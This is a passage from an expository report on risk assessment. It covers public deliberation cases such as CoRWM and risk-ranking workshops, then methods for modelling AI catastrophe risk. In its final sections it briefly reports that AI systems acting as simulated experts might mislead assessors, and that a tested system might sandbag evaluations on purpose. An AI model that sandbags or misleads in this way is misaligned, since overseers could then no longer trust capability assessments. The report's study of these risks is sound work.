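CoRWM conceded part of this, admitting that it had concentrated on public engagement early on and had not fully explained how it would use science. But it said it had always meant to rely on existing research because it had no time to commission more, and that most of the scientific work belonged to the later stage, when specialists scored the options. By then a panel set up by the environment department's chief scientific adviser was helping to choose the specialists and attending many of their sessions. At the end, CoRWM asked a group of senior scientists and engineers to review its use of science, and they judged it fit for purpose. The full record of their meeting is private, even though CoRWM had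 emphasised openness.

The timing helps to explain the disagreement. Ball left in mid-2005, before the main scoring workshops in December, so his first-hand evidence is about the earlier period. CoRWM's own account largely supports him on that period, but his evidence is less persuasive as a criticism of the final scores. Still, CoRWM made the improvement under pressure, which continued into January 2006, when the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, told CoRWM that it still needed stronger scientific input. The Society also wanted scientists to help set the weights, although those are value judgments.

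The recommendation gives little support to the claim that public opinion had pushed science aside. The House of Lords committee had already recommended burying the waste in 1999, and most specialists favoured it. The opposite objection is that Britain spent two and a half years and a good deal of money reaching an answer it already had. In CoRWM's defence, several earlier plans with scientific backing had collapsed because people refused to accept them. CoRWM added the right to volunteer and withdraw, and it gave storage a much larger role in case the search for a site failed again.

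The available evaluations are favourable, but not all are independent. *Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009), written by analysts who had worked on the scoring, describes the recommendations as "remarkably well-received". CoRWM's independent evaluator also concluded that the scoring was valid and useful, despite its limits. Neither evaluation shows that a town would agree to host the waste, which the House of Lords committee considered the real test.

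In *Deliberating Over Britain's Nuclear Waste*, Ball (2006) attributed the trouble to the lack of a science strategy and the poor use of experts, including social scientists. He thought that a process of this kind needed special skills and that CoRWM had started without them. He did not conclude that analysis and deliberation were incompatible.

The government accepted most of the recommendations but did not create an independent body to oversee the search for a site. It planned a new advisory committee instead, which the House of Lords committee considered a "watered down" version of CoRWM's proposal, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Scottish Government rejected the central recommendation and decided not to pursue deep burial, according to a later CoRWM document.

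### What entered American guidance

The committee's ideas soon reached official advice in the United States. In 1997 a commission that Congress had created to examine risk assessment and management published a framework with six stages: defining the problem, analysing the risks, examining the options, making a decision, acting on it and evaluating the results. Its diagram of the framework put the involvement of interested and affected parties at the centre, connected to every stage. The framework was close to the 1996 proposal but went further by covering what happens after the decision.

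Practice changed less. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government* (2003), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a risk assessment as four steps ending with risk characterisation, essentially the order in the 1983 Red Book. Only "some" assessments included consultation with interested and affected groups, mainly to make sure that the analysts had left nobody out. This consultation was still optional, even though the briefing says that leaving out an important group can invalidate the whole assessment.

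In 2009 the National Research Council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions*, a study EPA had requested. Its committee wanted EPA to start with the options for dealing with a problem, then design an assessment to help choose between them. It recommended formal arrangements for involving outsiders at every stage, with time limits to prevent delay and support for groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. But it insisted that this involvement not compromise the technical assessment, which should follow its own standards. The 1996 committee had wanted deliberation within the analysis as well as around it. The 2009 approach is easier for an agency to defend in court, but it could give analysts a reason to keep outsiders away from the assumptions that matter most.

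EPA adopted much of this approach in its 2014 framework for assessing risks to human health. The framework calls for assessors to plan the work with the officials who will use it, to formulate the problem before collecting data, and to consider how to involve the public. It is guidance, not a legal requirement, so an EPA office doesn't break a rule if it consults nobody until it has a draft.

Congress can make such steps compulsory. In 1996, the year the committee reported, it amended the law to require agencies to analyse how some of their rules would affect small businesses. It did not give people who live near a hazard a similar right to help decide what an assessment should cover, and public comment on a proposed rule remained the usual legal requirement.

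The law also limits what deliberation can achieve. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes statutes that set a maximum level of risk from those that require the best available technology or a balance between risk and cost. If a statute allows an agency to consider only the risk to health, residents can persuade its analysts to study house prices or fairness, but the agency may be unable to act on the findings.

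### What agencies kept for themselves

Agencies were most willing to adopt the early steps of the 1996 proposal. DOE let outsiders describe Hanford's possible futures, CoRWM let citizens suggest criteria, and EPA wrote problem formulation into its guidance. These steps take little control away from an agency, since it may get a longer list of questions but can still decide how many to answer.

The agencies were much more reluctant to commit themselves to what they would do afterwards. Before they began, the members of the first Hanford group asked DOE to commit only to studying their scenarios, and DOE largely kept that commitment. The river team's requirements would have cost more and limited DOE's control over the work, and DOE rejected them. The British government accepted the advice to bury the waste but did not accept an independent overseer who could have held it to the rest of the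 advice.

The agencies had respectable reasons for this. DOE was legally responsible for Hanford and had other urgent work to pay for, and British ministers answered to Parliament in a way that CoRWM did not. But an agency can keep its legal authority and still say in advance how much money is available, which questions are open, and what reasons it will give if it rejects the advice. At Hanford, a written charter covering those points would have cost almost nothing, and Holland thought drafting one should have been the river team's first task.

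## What tests and reviews have found

Nobody can know from a single case, such as Hanford or CoRWM, what would have happened without the deliberation, so researchers have run experiments and compared hundreds of published cases. In both kinds of work, it is hard to tell whether people judged a risk better or simply liked the process.

The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter in a 2008 review of the field, describes a 2003 experiment in which Arvai gave 378 people the same information about NASA's use of a nuclear generator on a space mission. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others that public participation had counted as much as expertise. The second group supported the decision more strongly, although both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly. People may therefore accept a decision more readily just because they believe the public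 had a say in it.

### Ranking risks in a workshop

Many American governments, including California's, tried to rank risks so they could set priorities. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, objected that most of these projects gave participants materials that made risks hard to compare, and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. Their team at Carnegie Mellon University designed a standard procedure and tried it on the health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school.

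Specialists first choose the risks and write a summary of each in the same format, so that readers can compare them line by line. In later workshops the procedure ran as follows:

1. Each participant reads the summaries and ranks the risks directly.
2. Participants rank the attributes of the risks, such as average deaths a year, by how much they matter. The organisers calculate the ranking of risks that these priorities imply.
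3. Participants compare the two rankings and revise their own.
4. The group discusses the risks with a facilitator and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final ranking, which may differ from the group's.

A parent might rank bus crashes first and infectious disease near the bottom, but also say that the number of seriously ill children matters most. A ranking calculated from that priority might put disease first. The parent may then realise that their own ranking overlooked illness, or may decide that a bus crash is worse in some way the attributes don't capture. Renn's citizens' panels used a similar check.

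*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to cover damage to nature and recruited lay people. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China, which found no cultural differences that substantially affected how well the method worked.

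The table gives the average correlation between participants' rankings, where 1 means everyone ranked the risks in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

| Participants | Risks | Agreement at first | Agreement at the end | Satisfaction with the group's ranking (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | Risks to students at an imaginary school | 0.59 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| 23 lay people | Ten hazards in an imaginary American county | 0.39 | 0.87 | No figure |
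| Five groups of 8 or 9 people in China | Ten environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| 26 lay people in three American groups | Ten homeland security hazards | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 | 4.8 |

Agreement rose every time, though in one of the homeland security groups it rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, which could be chance. Some increase is likely when people read the same summaries and then settle on a joint ranking.

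Morgan and colleagues also found that the direct and calculated rankings matched reasonably well. Participants ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered, much as the Sandia participants accepted the same site despite using different weights. Both kinds of consistency were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

This is good evidence that people's rankings are more than passing impressions. But the direct and calculated rankings are based on the same summaries, so if a summary understates a danger, both will probably rank it too low.

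### Hurricanes and nuclear terrorism

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis used the method in 2012 to compare natural disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks in the United States. They reviewed more than 400 publications to write the summaries. Each four-page summary covered 17 attributes, including average deaths a year, the most deaths in a single event, economic damage and how well scientists understood the hazard. The 26 participants, most of whom had answered online advertisements, each received $100 for five or six hours' work in Pittsburgh or Santa Monica.

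| Hazard | Rank by expected deaths | Average final ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
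| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Cyber-attack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The participants worried more about influenza and natural disasters than about terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security's strategic review had named six main drivers of risk, four of them related to terrorism and only one to natural disasters. A sample of 26 volunteers can't represent the country, but the result suggests that members of the public will not automatically rank the most frightening hazards first.

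The three groups produced similar lists except on nuclear terrorism, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Individual rankings of it were spread almost evenly. Participants had named the most deaths in a single event as one of the attributes that concerned them most, but they disagreed about how likely nuclear terrorism was. Some pointed out that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others thought that weapons had steadily advanced and spread throughout history, so terrorists would eventually get a nuclear weapon. Participants could not settle the argument using the summaries, because the estimates for this hazard had the widest range of all ten.

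Learning that a dispute is about probability and not about values is useful to an official. But the workshop gave participants no new evidence on that probability, and where a group ranked nuclear terrorism may have depended on who happened to be in the group.

On average, nuclear and anthrax attacks ranked lower than they would have by expected deaths, while hurricanes ranked higher. People may have discounted disasters that seemed remote, or they may have cared about other effects of hurricanes, such as forcing families from their homes. With only ten hazards, Lundberg and Willis could not separate the effects of different attributes on the rankings.

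The researchers checked for some common biases. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, but the later groups did not rank hurricanes significantly higher. People in Santa Monica, where earthquakes are a serious danger, did not rank them significantly higher than people in Pittsburgh did. These checks are sensible, but 26 people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a nationally representative survey, which was meant to capture people's quicker, more intuitive reactions, and found evidence that the method worked as intended. Because the study tested the whole procedure, it can't show how much of the effect came from discussion and how much from reading the summaries. The department has since adapted the method for its own use. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking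 Risks*, officials used it to agree on which cross-border threats stood out in a list that included terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species.

### Beierle's 239 cases

Workshops about imaginary schools or national hazards don't commit anyone to a decision. People involved in real decisions have money and health at stake, and in 1999 EPA's Science Advisory Board worried that they might set aside good science to reach agreement. Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, looked for signs of this in published case studies.

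His team screened more than 1,800 American cases and kept 239, most of them about local matters such as cleaning up a site or managing a park. The researchers coded more than 100 features of each case, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded codes that were only guesses. They practised in pairs until they agreed at least two-thirds of the time. That is an accepted standard for such work, but it leaves room for error.

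They judged the quality of the outcome by eight criteria. Four compared the decision with a likely alternative: whether it was more cost-effective, whether it made some parties better off and none worse off, whether participants or the case's author thought it better, and whether it was better by some other measure, such as its scientific basis. The other four covered whether participants had added information, technical analysis, new ideas or a broader view of the problem. Of the 172 cases with enough information, 117 scored high.

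A separate score measured the science available to participants, through their own training or through access to experts. Both scores rose with the intensity of the process:

| Type of process | High score for outcome | High score for scientific resources |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation or mediation | 81% | 92% |
| Advisory committee seeking consensus | 69% | 85% |
| Advisory committee not seeking consensus | 63% | 66% |
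| Public meetings | About 52% | 39% |

During the cleanup of Fort Ord, an army base in California, the advisory committee did not seek consensus or recommend policies. Its members had little technical training or outside help and little influence on the technical decisions. In contrast, the US Department of Energy (DOE) asked a committee for the cleanup of Fernald, a nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, to reach consensus on questions such as how clean the land should be and where the waste should go. The members worked with consultants for two years, and DOE credited their plan with saving more than $2 billion.

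Beierle suggested that seeking consensus improves the science, because opponents have a reason to expose each other's weak evidence and then need information that both sides trust. This is plausible, but processes that seek consensus also tend to last longer and have more money and more committed members. Fernald had all of these advantages, so the comparison can't show that seeking consensus improved the science.

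The scores are also less reliable than the percentages make them look. Researchers could score cost-effectiveness, probably the most concrete criterion, in only 18 cases, and half of those scored high. Seventy-two of the 172 outcome scores rest on a single criterion. The alternative used for comparison was often one that a participant or author had only imagined. Counting a decision as good because it left nobody worse off also comes close to treating agreement as quality, which favours processes that aim for agreement.

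Scores for scientific resources and for outcomes were only weakly correlated (0.22). In some cases, well-informed participants had too little influence to improve the decision. The two scores also measure different things, since a group can please its members without using much science.

To check whether a tendency to publish successes had skewed the results, Beierle separated out the cases that authors had picked to illustrate success or failure, or that someone closely involved had written. About 73 percent of these potentially biased cases scored high for outcome, compared with 68 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that exaggeration wasn't a major problem, but failures could still be missing because the comparison includes only published cases, not committees that fell apart and that nobody wrote about.

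### The 2008 review

The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) is the closest thing to a follow-up to the 1996 report. EPA, DOE and the Food and Drug Administration requested the study, and Paul Stern, who had directed the 1996 study, edited it with Thomas Dietz. The panel concluded that public participation, when done well, improves the quality of decisions, makes them more legitimate to the people affected, and leaves everyone better able to take part next time.

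The panel found few true experiments and relied largely on comparisons between more and less participatory processes. One of the more careful comparisons, by Langbein, covered six rules that the EPA wrote in the usual way and eight that it negotiated with interested parties. The 152 participants who responded rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 points, including scientific quality, but those rules led to just as many lawsuits.

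Another set of studies compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness and thought their policies more effective, but they did worse on a measure of how much they cooperated. This may be because the programme attracted harder problems, or because people change their opinions of one another sooner than their behaviour.

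The panel acknowledged another weakness of ratings like these. Someone who enjoyed the meetings may also rate the science highly, which researchers call a halo effect. If 20 members of the same committee share this bias, it enters the survey results 20 times.

One of the panel's most important conclusions is that legitimacy and quality usually rise together. The broadest evidence for this came from later work by Beierle and Jerry Cayford on the same 239 cases, which found that quality, trust, conflict resolution and two other goals were positively correlated, typically at 0.46. That is evidence against the fear that involving the public must damage the science. But the 2008 review and Beierle's study do not independently confirm each other, and readers who coded a case as a success on one measure may have been inclined to do the same on the others. Beierle and Cayford also warned that intensive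 processes sometimes reached consensus by "leaving out participants or ignoring issues".

The National Academies panel also recognised that researchers who study participation often favour it. It argued that this bias matters less for comparisons between designs than for the overall verdict on participation, and that the literature contains many disappointing results. It found that a badly run process could turn out worse than a less participatory one.

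The panel's favourable verdict therefore comes with conditions. Parties without scientific training may need technical help before any good outcome is possible. Organisers must pay special attention to the quality of the science where scientists disagree, and to legitimacy where people distrust the agency. More meeting time and standing committees also help. Among eight DOE cleanup sites, the two whose boards met for two days every other month and had standing committees got the best ratings, and the two that had neither got the worst. The panel also wanted agencies to show a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*), a commitment that DOE's river team at Hanford lacked.

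### Polarisation and confident speakers

People who already lean the same way can talk each other into a more extreme position, because most of the arguments they hear favour their own side. Researchers call this group polarisation. It makes deliberation harder to evaluate, because people in a polarised group may report that they learned a lot, agreed and enjoyed the day.

The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues designed deliberative polls partly to avoid such one-sidedness. Organizers recruit a random sample, give participants balanced briefings, and have them question experts and talk in small groups with professional facilitators. They interview participants before and after to see what changed, and in some of the studies they also interviewed a control group that did not deliberate. According to the National Academies panel, participants gained factual knowledge, and those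 who learned most changed their opinions most. Opinion change was unrelated to social status, which is some evidence that better-off participants were not simply persuading everyone else.

After deliberating in the polls, however, groups were as likely to have moved further apart as closer together. Participants did agree more about how the options relate to one another. Suppose the choices for nuclear waste are to bury it now, bury it in fifty years or store it indefinitely. Someone who most wants to bury it now would normally prefer burial in fifty years to indefinite storage. When more people order the options along the same line, majority voting is less likely to produce a cycle in which each option loses to another, even if people still disagree about which option is best.

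Dietz, Stern and Dan asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that absorb carbon dioxide, and randomly assigned some of them to a structured small-group discussion first. In these discussions, people wrote down ideas alone before sharing them in turn, so that quick talkers couldn't set the agenda. Those who had deliberated considered more issues, and their existing attitudes had less influence on their answers. They did not converge on a common view, and the average amount they would pay did not change. This is some of the clearest evidence that deliberation can broaden people's reasoning without pushing them towards one answer.

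In the risk-ranking workshops, a facilitator invites different views, and participants give a final individual ranking after the group has ranked the hazards. Lundberg and Willis estimated that an individual's final ranking of a hazard rose by about two-thirds of a position for each position higher the group had placed it, and by about a third for each position higher the individual had originally placed it. They took this, together with high ratings for openness, as a sign that the group had not forced a consensus.

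People evidently kept some of their own opinions. But these figures don't show whether a group followed the best argument or its most confident member, and people may not notice when a speaker's confidence has persuaded them. In a better test, everyone would get the summaries and rank the risks twice, but only a randomly chosen half would discuss the risks between rankings.

### Accuracy about rare disasters

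Researchers can measure learning, agreement, trust and the range of concerns by the end of a process. The deliberative polls tested factual knowledge, the ranking workshops measured agreement, and the estuary surveys measured trust. The tree-planting experiment tracked how many issues people considered, and Beierle's team recorded when participants had added something the agency lacked. None of these studies compared a group's estimate of a rare disaster's likelihood with what later happened.

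It would be hard to tell from outcomes which of two groups had better estimated the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one group puts the chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The first estimate is a hundred times the second and could justify a far larger budget for prevention. Yet the chance of thirty years without an attack is about 97 percent under the first estimate and more than 99.9 percent under the second. Thirty years without an attack would therefore give an evaluator almost no evidence about which group had judged better.

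Researchers could instead ask groups about hazards that happen often, withhold the statistics, and see whether discussion brings their estimates closer to the true figures. This would test the groups' judgement, but success with hurricanes would not necessarily mean success with nuclear terrorism. A group that is wrong about hurricanes can be corrected using records, whereas the participants in 2012 had to argue about nuclear terrorism from competing readings of history.

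## What AI catastrophe models calculate and where judgment enters

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people who estimate the chance of one have as little evidence to check their estimates against as the groups who argued about nuclear terrorism. Modellers therefore split a catastrophe into smaller events, some of which are common enough to count or easy enough to test. For example, nobody knows how often an AI system will help someone cause a billion dollars of damage, but incident reports give some idea of how often criminals attack companies' computers and how far they get.

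The idea behind AI catastrophe models comes from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, traces it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts on that study estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by giving a probability to each failure that could contribute to one and then combining the probabilities. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, because it can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs.

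### Why regulators want numbers

The companies that build the most powerful AI models publish frameworks describing when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Most set thresholds by what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber attacks and found that they generally lacked probabilities and often relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few contained numbers. Magic, an AI company, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for an expert. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later dropped the figure.

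Even a precise capability threshold doesn't measure risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to use the capability and how good the defences are. Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Lawmakers have started to ask for something similar for AI. Developers of the most advanced models agree to analyze "systemic" risks using "state of the art" modeling methods if they sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code does not define the state of the art, and there is no consensus on what it is, according to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by its possible result, an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in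 damage, and requires developers to publish assessments of such risks.

California's figures define how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but not how likely it must be before a developer has to stop. People still have to estimate the probability and decide how high a probability is acceptable.

### From a scenario to a number

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, describe a way to produce such estimates. They have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. They believe it would also suit chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but do not claim this for slower effects such as job losses.

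The modellers start by listing who might cause harm, to whom and how. For cyber attacks, their lists produced 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and mostly kept kinds of attack that were already common, plus a few new ones that AI might make possible. They then split each remaining scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack would do.

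Modelers have to judge how finely to split the steps. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and a detailed model shows which step is hardest for an attacker. But a detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question. Two experts answering the same narrow question may also picture different attacks, and then their combined answers may not match any possible attack.

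Next, the modellers estimate the risk without AI, using historical frequencies and case studies, and ask specialists to review the figures. To test whether one reviewer was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he read the figures critically and that the false ones were noticeably wrong, but it is weak evidence that the other nine were right.

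An invented scenario shows how the calculation works. Suppose people make four attempts a year, and each attempt has to get through three steps with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1:

4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 events a year

That is one event every 25 years on average. If each event does $1 billion of damage, the expected annual loss is $40 million.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

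Researchers could find out how AI changes these figures by having some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. These experiments, called uplift studies, are expensive, and their results go out of date when a better model appears. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do.

Experts have to estimate how a benchmark score relates to the probability that an attack will succeed, because the benchmark doesn't measure that probability. The modellers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five of them. For each task, they ask the experts how likely an attacker using an AI system would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest one the system could solve more than nine times in ten. The answers form a curve. Once someone has tested a new AI system on the benchmark,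 modellers can read a probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and may revise them. For each question they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. This resembles the group Delphi that Renn used, except that nobody has to defend an estimate far from the median. One model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant danger well.

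Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in place of the experts. They had it answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged the results. Its estimates followed much the same trend as those from one of two human expert groups, for similar reasons. But the two human groups had differed, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. The workshop paper also raises the worry that the AI systems making the estimates belong to the same family as the systems being assessed and may share their blind spots, or even have reasons to mislead.

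Now suppose the experts conclude that AI would raise the chances at the three steps to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.192 events a year

This is about one event every five years, or 4.8 times as many as before. The expected annual loss rises from $40 million to $192 million. The first chance goes up by only a fifth and the other two no more than double, but the increases multiply. If AI also led more people to try, and attempts doubled to eight a year, the expected loss would double to $384 million.

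The inputs to this calculation come from very different places:

| Input | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 4 | Data, where good incident records exist; otherwise expert judgment |
| Chances at each step without AI | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Data from past cases, which experts adjust |
| The AI system's benchmark score | Not shown | Data |
| Chances at each step with AI | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Expert judgment |
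| Damage from each event | $1 billion | Data and expert judgment |
| Which harms count as damage | Financial loss only | Value choice |
| Which scenarios to model | One | Expert judgment about what is likely, and a value choice about what matters |
| How much annual loss is too much | Not set | Value choice |

The whole increase from $40 million to $192 million comes from the fourth row. The benchmark score is a measurement, but it affects the result only through the experts' opinion of what it means for an attacker.

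Several of the value choices are easy to miss. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues measured harm in US dollars. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers might cost little money but delay urgent treatment, and the model would count the delay only if somebody put a price on it. Using an average also hides whether losses come from a few large events or many small ones. If the attempts are independent, AI raises the chance of at least one event in a year from about 4 percent to about 18 percent, so most years would still have no loss. If there were instead 192 smaller attacks a year, each costing $1 million, the expected loss would be the same, but no attack would come near California's definition of a catastrophe. The 1996 committee made much the same point when it compared cancer risks.

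### Keeping the disagreement visible

So far the example has used a single figure for each step. The full method uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from the range an expert gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible losses, so the modellers can say, for example, that they are 90 percent confident annual damage will exceed a certain amount. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it leaves out the role of chance in whether an attack succeeds in a particular year.

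The result can depend on how the modellers combine the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert accepts the higher figures, and another thinks AI makes no difference and keeps the original ones. Averaging their figures for each step would give 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, or about 0.1 events a year, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in each run from a single expert. About half the runs then give results around 0.04 and half around 0.192, so the disagreement is visible in the full set of results, though not in their average of about 0.12.

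In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) used the method to build nine models of cyber attacks. They estimated that AI increased the risk across the different types of attack, in some scenarios because attackers could do things they couldn't do before, and in others because they could make more attempts or needed less skill. These estimates combine the opinions of human and simulated experts about what AI will do, and are not measurements of extra damage.

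### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the chances gives the right answer only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues define their estimates this way, but the condition is easy to forget.

Suppose half the attempts in the example come from skilled attackers, whose chances at the three steps are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.35. The other half come from beginners, whose chances are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, as before. But a skilled attacker gets through all three steps about 22 percent of the time, and a beginner almost never does. Four attempts a year therefore lead to about 0.44 events, more than twice the 0.192 from multiplying the averages. Most beginners fail at the first step, so whoever reaches the third is probably skilled. An expert who pictures an average attacker at every step will underestimate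 the risk.

According to the workshop paper, most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others too, so an expert who underrates it at one step is likely to underrate it throughout. Modelling the connections is hard because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and each pair may need another guess. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out an obvious connection: more people may attempt an attack as its chance of success rises.

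A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences, and a table giving the probability of each outcome under every combination of influences. In the example, an arrow would run from the attacker's skill to each of the three steps. The probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50 to 75 percent when an attempt gets past the first step, and to 95 percent when it gets past the second.

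Murray and colleagues use simple networks of this kind to combine their estimates. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on thresholds, want to use larger ones to model everything that affects whether AI has pushed a type of risk past a threshold, including how well defences are working, rather than follow one kind of attack through to the damage. The last variable in the network might have four states, from "low" to "intolerable", and its probabilities would change whenever someone entered a new test result or incident. Analysts could also work backwards from "intolerable" to see which developments would most likely lead there.

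This is still mostly a proposal. Jackson and colleagues drew an illustrative network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, but they did not build a working model that a developer could use to check whether it had crossed a threshold. They found no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities the network needs. The probability tables also grow quickly, since a variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities. Because the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, it also can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

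Even a finished network would not define the most important label, "intolerable". Jackson and colleagues write that deciding what counts as intolerable is "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks mostly did not choose the risk and are poorly placed to make their concerns heard.

### Covering more ground with rougher estimates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, worry, by contrast, that a detailed study of a few scenarios will miss the one that matters. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

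The assessors go through a long list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest level that is plausible for the system and look for harms that would then become possible. They consider harms that could come from the system being very good at something dangerous, from its mistakes, or from both together, as when a system plans well but misunderstands its safety instructions.

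For each scenario, assessors might multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They would then report the result as a band instead of an exact figure. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe.

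In the invented scenario, the yearly chance of at least one event was about 4 percent without AI, below the top band, and about 18 percent with AI, inside it. The bands discourage people from mistaking a guess for a precise measurement. They can also hide a large change, because a rise from 10 to 45 percent would stay within the top band.

A spreadsheet turns each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows, for each group of system features, the highest level that any scenario reached. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose these rules so that minor scenarios would not dilute a serious one and the team would not underestimate the danger.

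These rules are value choices. They build caution into a figure that readers may take for a best estimate. They also give a system with ten equally serious scenarios the same top score as a system with one, although a separate table shows the number of scenarios. Risk specialists who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks up complicated scenarios and records uncertainty. They also wanted assessors to do calibration exercises first, which seems wise because so much depends on the assessors' judgment.

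### Missing scenarios and missing disasters

Leading developers of all three methods helped write the workshop paper, so its admissions of weakness are more convincing than its defence of modelling.

No set of scenarios covers everything AI could do. Nine models of cyber attacks leave out many other kinds, and loss of control has no historical cases to suggest which scenarios to include. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current risk totals may be lower bounds. If so, a total above a regulator's limit would be a reason to act, but a total below it would not show that the system was safe, because the missing scenarios might add enough risk to exceed the limit. A total above the limit could also be too high, since experts can exaggerate the risk from the scenarios that are included.

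The estimates of damage may also be too low. Murray and colleagues ask experts about the average damage and how unsure they are of it, but not about the full range of damage from ordinary attacks to the worst. If a few attacks do far more damage than the rest, the method will probably underestimate the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, but the method's limited coverage of them is a weakness when it is used to assess catastrophes.

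Another error could affect every scenario at once, because all the models assume that tests reveal what an AI system can do. Testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, or the system may have deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, the modellers would start from a benchmark score that was too low and underestimate the risk in each model, and adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

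The hardest problem is checking the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no past AI catastrophes to compare these models with. The workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested testing parts of a model. For example, researchers could use a model to predict how much AI will help people in an uplift study, then run the study to check the prediction.

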